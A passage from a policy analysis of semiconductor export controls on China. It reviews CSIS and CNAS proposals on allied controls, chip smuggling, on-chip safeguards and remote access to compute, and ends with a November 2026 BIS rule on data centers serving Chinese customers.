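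Their conclusion that allies have "most or all" of the authority they need is too strong for this program. It holds for equipment lists, which several allies have already extended. It is weaker for services, because a European company could dispute that servicing a commercial chip factory contributes to weapons of mass destruction. By their own account, no ally has an equivalent of the FDPR, and Germany believes it needs sanctions to single out China.

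Allen and Goldston have a precedent for interpreting existing legal powers flexibly. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions that they had previously thought would require new laws. But the invasion gave those governments a reason to act that they do not have with China. Former US officials cited in the paper said that allied governments did not really understand why Washington was imposing its controls on China, or see a common security justification for them.

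Enforcement can fail even where the law is clear. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American rules. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. According to reports that month, another Chinese company, Sophgo, had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei.

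Allen had made enforcement his main recommendation in 2023. Former officials told his team that the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company within days, but the United States could take years to expose its illegal activity. BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Allen and his CSIS colleagues asked for an extra $44.6 million a year for the agency, including $25 million for better technology and the staff to use it. BIS's 2024 budget of $222.4 million was still almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025. Even if an ally copied every American rule, it would need many more people to enforce them.

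### Costs to allies and Chinese retaliation

Allied companies have a great deal to lose in China. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales went there in the first three quarters of 2024. Roughly 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022, although these included foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have invested more than $20 billion in Chinese factories. Germany was reluctant when American officials asked it in 2024 to stop shipments of Zeiss components to China.

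Allen replies that controls on equipment mostly change where companies sell it, because if Chinese factories cannot buy advanced machines, factories elsewhere will buy them and make the chips. He quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who told investors in 2024 that the company models global demand for wafers and does not model China separately.

The reply is strongest for ASML's most advanced machines, because any factory that needs one must buy it from ASML. A toolmaker with American competitors could lose the replacement sale to one of them. The reply is also weak for older equipment. Allen says fear of Chinese overcapacity has made companies elsewhere wary of investing in older types of chip, and that toolmakers sell the machines to make them largely to China. If governments extended controls to those machines, much of the lost demand might not reappear in other countries.

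Beijing has also threatened governments that cooperate with Washington. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that Dutch alignment would "not be without consequences". After Japan announced further equipment controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. It is now better able to do so, because rules that took effect in December 2024 let it restrict exports to a particular country or company and control some foreign goods made with Chinese technology. Within days of the rules taking effect, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

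Allen and Goldston accept that allies' concerns about retaliation and lost sales are legitimate. But they argue that controls with exceptions for commercial buyers will fail, as the early American ones did, so allies that are serious about keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military must accept the risk. They do not propose to compensate allies or share the losses. James Lewis, also writing for CSIS, thought partners would need some benefit in return, and South Korea's hesitation suggests he was right.

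### Does pressure speed up China's self-reliance?

Critics also argue that controls give China a reason to build its own industry. Allen's 2025 testimony was largely a response to this claim. He pointed to YMTC, a Chinese memory chipmaker that began replacing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US export controls applied to it. According to Nikkei Asia, the effort occupied more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers.

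This shows that YMTC's campaign came before controls on the company but after American pressure on China had begun. In April 2018 the United States had imposed export controls on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Allen told senators that Chinese leaders saw the action as a turning point, and that YMTC acted because it feared being next. The example therefore partly supports the critics. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that set targets for self-sufficiency in chips, is better evidence for Allen because it dates from 2015, three years before the ZTE case.

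Allen accepts that controls increased China's desire for self-reliance but denies that desire alone produces results. He cites a 2024 study by Bernstein Research, an investment research firm, which compared China's progress in different parts of the chip industry. In Allen's reading, the complexity of each market and technology predicted progress better than the severity of controls did. China was likely to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without American controls to provoke it.

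These comparisons cannot show how much difference the controls made. Washington chose to restrict technologies that were especially hard to copy, so China would probably have advanced slowly in them even without the controls. China built a solar cell industry without foreign restrictions, but that doesn't show how fast it would have built a chip industry without them. Allen acknowledges this problem and says that controls have helped Chinese companies at some times and hindered them at others.

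Allen argues more firmly that no concession would change China's aims. He told senators that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy the technology and keep supporting its own shipyards. He concluded that the United States and its allies should concentrate on making China's self-reliance as expensive and complicated as possible. This strengthens the case for allied controls, since every advanced machine an ally sells to China makes self-reliance cheaper.

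### Allied changes since 2025 and the MATCH Act

Allies have continued to add equipment to their export control lists. On April 1, 2025, the Netherlands began requiring licenses for more measuring and testing equipment, and for software that optimizes advanced chip production. Japan announced plans in January 2025 to add 21 items, including more chipmaking equipment. It also added 42 entities to its list of buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction, and officials told CSIS they planned a separate list of military buyers. German officials expected further national controls by mid-2025. The EU has added chips and chipmaking tools to its common list.

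South Korea has moved more slowly. Its law used to allow controls only on items that the international regimes had agreed to control. An August 2024 amendment added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could cover an arrangement such as the US-Dutch-Japanese deal. As of March 2025, South Korea had not used this power for advanced chip technology. The United States had by then extended the FDPR to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but left open the possibility of an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

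Congress may soon apply similar pressure to the Netherlands and Japan. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict sales and servicing of equipment made by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission.

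The bill would close part of the services gap that Wolf identified in 2023, and its 150-day deadline is much shorter than the nine to eleven months that Japan and the Netherlands took. But Chinese factories could still use those 150 days to stockpile again unless restrictions applied during that period.

The bill would also compel allies, whereas Allen and Goldston wrote that the United States had to persuade them. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a POLITICO story. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls were effective, with no leakage. Allen's complaint is mainly that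 those controls leave out some services and buyers, which could be true even if Šefčovič is right about the goods Europe already restricts.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that this was the last approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove another chip measure from that year's bill. As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law.

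## What has CNAS proposed on export control reform and AI compute?

CNAS researchers share Allen's interest in what allies can do under their own laws. They have also worked on how Washington should judge whether its controls succeed and how to govern AI compute, the computing power that advanced chips supply in data centers. Neither CNAS nor CSIS takes institutional positions, so these proposals are the researchers' own.

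### Reforming the American system

CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), by Hannah Kelley, presents ideas from a working group of experts in industry, academia and policy. Kelley thought American law was already adequate, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports for many reasons, including human rights. The harder task was getting other countries to do the same. In the 1970s the United States dominated commercial nuclear energy enough to keep Taiwan and South Korea from developing their own nuclear sites, but by 2022 it needed help from Japan and the Netherlands to keep chipmaking tools from China.

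Kelley recommended a new regime of "techno-democracies" to complement the existing ones and coordinate both export controls and investment screening. Because political support for a regime takes time to build, Kelley also proposed that allies use Wassenaar's Experts Group to coordinate controls among a few members, rather than negotiate a long series of separate deals that might fragment supply chains. The group brings together the right specialists, but Russia belongs to it, so allies would have to discuss anything aimed at Russia or China elsewhere.

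In Washington, Kelley wanted a high-level special envoy for export controls, backed by the Commerce and State departments. This would partly address James Lewis's complaint that the officials leading the work were too junior to win over other governments. A new unit at Commerce would study the long-term economic effects of controls, as a Treasury unit does for sanctions.

Emily Kilcrease, who directs CNAS's program on energy, economics and security, made the same point about evidence in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024), her testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. BIS's budget grew from $101 million in 2012 to $191 million in 2023, but much of the increase went to inflation, pay raises and duties unrelated to export controls. BIS received between 24,000 and 31,000 license applications a year in 2014 and 2015, and nearly 40,000 in 2020. Kilcrease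 asked Congress for a larger BIS budget and regular reviews of the Commerce Control List, which she doubted still covered the technologies that matter most to security.

She also proposed that Congress assess controls that apply to all of China, like those of October 2022, by examining whether they work, what they cost American companies, and whether the main foreign producers can be persuaded to join. As an example of failure, she cited satellite technology, which the United States restricted and Europe did not. European companies helped China advance while American companies lost the revenue.

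Kilcrease had particular doubts about the FDPR. It binds a foreign factory only while the factory uses American tools, which gives the owner a reason to switch to Dutch or Japanese ones. This is legal, though it may take years. Investigators also struggle to track goods that one foreign company makes without American parts and sells to another. Her argument adds to the case for Allen and Goldston's proposal that allies adopt their own versions of the FDPR. If Japan and the Netherlands did so, a factory could not escape controls by switching to their machines.

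Kilcrease thought a new regime could complement Wassenaar but reported that key partners doubted it was viable. She suggested that broader economic agreements or stronger national laws might serve instead, and she favored whichever option the most countries would accept. She told senators that most allies could impose only controls agreed in the multilateral regimes. Allen and Goldston's later survey suggests that allies were more able to impose their own national controls than she believed.

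### From the 2023 chip deal to a trade agreement

Kilcrease first made her case for allied chip controls in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, January 2023). She called the new unilateral controls "a risky gamble" and urged officials to seek agreement first on the most important chokepoints and on the American goods that foreign suppliers could most easily replace.

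Kilcrease (2025), writing in July in *Choking on Export Controls?*, judged the deal with Japan and the Netherlands a political success because three governments had acted together in peacetime, outside the multilateral regimes, on a problem specific to China. But she also called it "a single tactical victory" and, like Wolf, noted that neither ally had matched every American control. Her concern had shifted since 2023 from whether allies would join at all to how much they had left out.

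Kilcrease partly credited the deal to goodwill from cooperation on Russia. That makes the deal harder to repeat, because the goodwill came from a war in Europe and did not depend on allies sharing Washington's view of China.

Trade agreements might give partners a more lasting reason to cooperate. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States negotiate a sectoral agreement on chip supply. Kilcrease and Gertz outlined a binding version for mature chips, the older types used in cars and appliances. Members would exclude Chinese mature chips from government purchasing and keep that market open to one another. Export controls could do little about these chips because, as Kilcrease told senators, China already has the technology to make them. The agreement would also bring partners customers, whereas export controls require them to give customers up.

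### Smuggling and location checks

Once a chip has left the United States, enforcement depends heavily on what happens in other countries. In October 2023, CNAS's best guess was that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the AI training compute that China acquired that year (range 1 to 40 percent).

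The two estimates are a poor guide to how fast smuggling grew, because the first was a forecast based on very little information and the second came from a model that extrapolated from reported cases. CNAS also found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips but considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Even the low end of the range, 10,000 chips, is a serious problem for BIS. One reported order of 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips was worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, about nine times BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

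CNAS wanted Congress to grant the White House's request of $313 million for BIS in 2026, an increase of 64 percent. It also proposed requiring anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled chips in a transaction involving a foreign place or company to notify BIS within a month. Under a proposed rewards program, both foreigners and Americans could report violations and receive a share of the penalty. The program would be modeled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has received tips from at least 130 countries.

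These proposals would mostly enlist foreign companies and informants under American law. Foreign governments can contribute police powers, which BIS lacks in the countries where the chips are. Singapore, for example, arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

The main technical safeguard CNAS proposes is a location check. Trusted servers in known places send a query to a chip and time its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves the chip is within a certain distance of the server. According to CNAS, chip designers could add the feature through a software update, and BIS could require foreign buyers to run the check periodically. The check would reveal only a chip's rough location. If a chip stopped replying, BIS would know something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. Investigators would probably need the local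 government's help to find it.

### Safeguards built into chips

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a stronger safeguard, a security module on every high-performance data center chip. The chip would run only with current software and, where regulators required one, a valid operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A protected area of the chip could also confirm facts about how the chip was used, such as the amount of computation in a training run, without exposing the customer's data.

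Apple and Google already use similar features in phones and data centers, but companies do not usually design them to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The paper estimates that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the features secure enough. As an intermediate step, firms could build chips on which tampering leaves permanent signs, which would be useful wherever inspectors could visit occasionally.

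Few governments would have to agree, because a handful of allied countries supply everything needed for the most advanced chips. CNAS proposed that Washington discuss common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and raise the idea in any talks on a new multilateral regime. Governments would also need a way to track who owns the chips. In return for secure designs, the Commerce Department could promise chip companies not to extend export controls to more countries.

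Allies would benefit from that promise too, since their companies could buy chips more freely. But they would still have reason to ask who controlled the operating licenses, because an American agency with the power to renew them could also refuse, shutting down data centers in Europe or Asia.

### Why controls on goods miss rented computing power

Wassenaar has sometimes managed to control chipmaking technology that crosses borders. Its members adopted the Dutch restrictions on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in December 2019, according to Egan (2025) in *Global Compute and National Security*. Export controls traditionally deal with things that cross borders, but computing power does not have to cross them in the same way.

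Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train an AI model on chips that it cannot legally import. A data center in Malaysia buys the chips, and the Shanghai company rents time on them over the internet to train its model. A control based on the item and its destination treats this as a sale to Malaysia, because the chips stay there. A location check would show every chip in the right place. To stop the arrangement, a government has to regulate what the data center sells and to whom.

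Renting AI chips has one advantage over selling them, which is that the owner can cut off the customer. Egan and Lennart Heim argued for renting in the CNAS commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. The owner must still know who the customer is, which is difficult when companies rent through subsidiaries or intermediaries.

### Conditions for data centers abroad

Janet Egan, a CNAS researcher who previously worked for the Australian government, proposed managing this through partnerships. The United States and its closest allies would keep the largest computing clusters, and American companies would supply less powerful ones to the rest of the world. Egan argued that restrictions alone would push other countries to seek suppliers outside American control.

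Egan's conditions varied by partner. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a deal with the United Arab Emirates that reportedly allowed it to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. For such projects, Egan wanted strong physical and digital security, checks on who was renting computing power, and safeguards against moving chips to China. Brazil would have to prevent China from remotely using the most powerful clusters. In exchange, the United States would cooperate with Brazil on other uses of AI, such as agriculture.

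Egan proposed asking Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact, to host or help run the most advanced projects. She suggested Pine Gap, the joint American-Australian intelligence site in the Australian desert, as a precedent for a secure data center. She also wanted BIS to send more staff to work with the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea, whose companies supply essential parts of the chip industry. Common security standards for data centers could come through the G7, the OECD and technical standards bodies, though Egan acknowledged that such bodies are slow and often work by consensus.

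The Emirati case also shows how hard it is to verify a partner's promises. The Emirati company G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments to receive American chips for a data center run by Microsoft. Those investments reportedly went to a fund that, like G42, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser.

Egan thought Washington could insist on strict terms because China could barely meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone supply the Gulf. She expected that advantage to be temporary, so her plan works best if governments agree on security terms before China can export chips in large numbers.

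### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had already tried to set export terms for most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The closest allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other adversaries could not buy them at all. Companies in the large middle tier could buy limited quantities, or more if they met security standards and gave up Chinese technology. The rule also required companies to stop Chinese customers from training frontier AI models through the cloud.

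Many of these conditions resemble Egan's, and she recommended the rule's security requirements as a baseline for deals in the Gulf. She objected to how Washington imposed them. Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's place in the middle tier, which also included India and Israel, "incomprehensible". The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule had divided EU members between tiers, although they share a single market.

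The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and no one ever enforced it. BIS formally removed it only in November 2026, when it issued a replacement aimed at remote access.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Kilcrease had wanted BIS to have enough staff to plan such policies itself.

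The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) bases the license requirement on who the data center's customers are. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. In the Malaysian example, the exporter would now need a license even though the chips never left Malaysia. If the data center took on the Shanghai company later, the data center would need a license at that point. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

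A second provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore build a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the rule tightens the checks that chip factories must make on some of their customers.

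BIS also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it would consider restricting imports from their countries, requiring more licenses, lowering their status under US export rules and penalizing the companies involved. These threats may be necessary because BIS cannot easily inspect customer records in Jakarta or São Paulo. But threatening governments is a very different way to get their help than the partnerships Egan proposed. Under the rule, Brazil now faces the restriction she recommended but does not get the cooperation she wanted to offer in return.

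The policy is almost entirely unilateral. It took effect on the day of publication, and the 60-day comment period began only then. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, with no role for allies. The policy is still narrower than the Diffusion Rule, because it sets no worldwide tiers and countries such as Poland and India are not among the five. An allied data center without Chinese customers should notice little change beyond extra checks.

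Pax Silica, the coalition on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025, does not make the policy any more collective. Its founding declaration is a political statement with a general promise to protect sensitive technology, but no common control list and no duty to require licenses. Singapore signed the declaration, and less than a year later BIS included Singapore among the five countries.

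### Controls as bargaining chips

Allies also have to consider whether an American control will last. Chip controls were a sticking point in US-China trade talks in the summer of 2025. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025), which CNAS also published, warned of a perception that "national security can be traded away for commercial gain". The article accepted that the administration could loosen some controls to win trade concessions, but recommended that officials specify which ones were not negotiable and assure allies that policy would be consistent. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* likewise criticized controls that Washington treats as negotiable.

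The administration's handling of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, shows why they were worried. It restricted exports of the chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as leverage in the talks with China.

The administration answered that selling China some chips serves American security. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that China would get only Nvidia's lesser products and that its developers would come to depend on American technology. In another CNAS commentary, Egan called it an "illusion" that chip sales could trap China in the American system. China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers, which Allen described to senators, support her view.

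Officials also say that promoting American technology and protecting it go together. BIS repeated this when it announced the November 2026 rule, which tightened limits on China's access to computing power. The rule is stronger evidence of commitment than any statement, but allies would be relying on a regulation that the administration can change by itself, and the H20 restriction lasted about three months.
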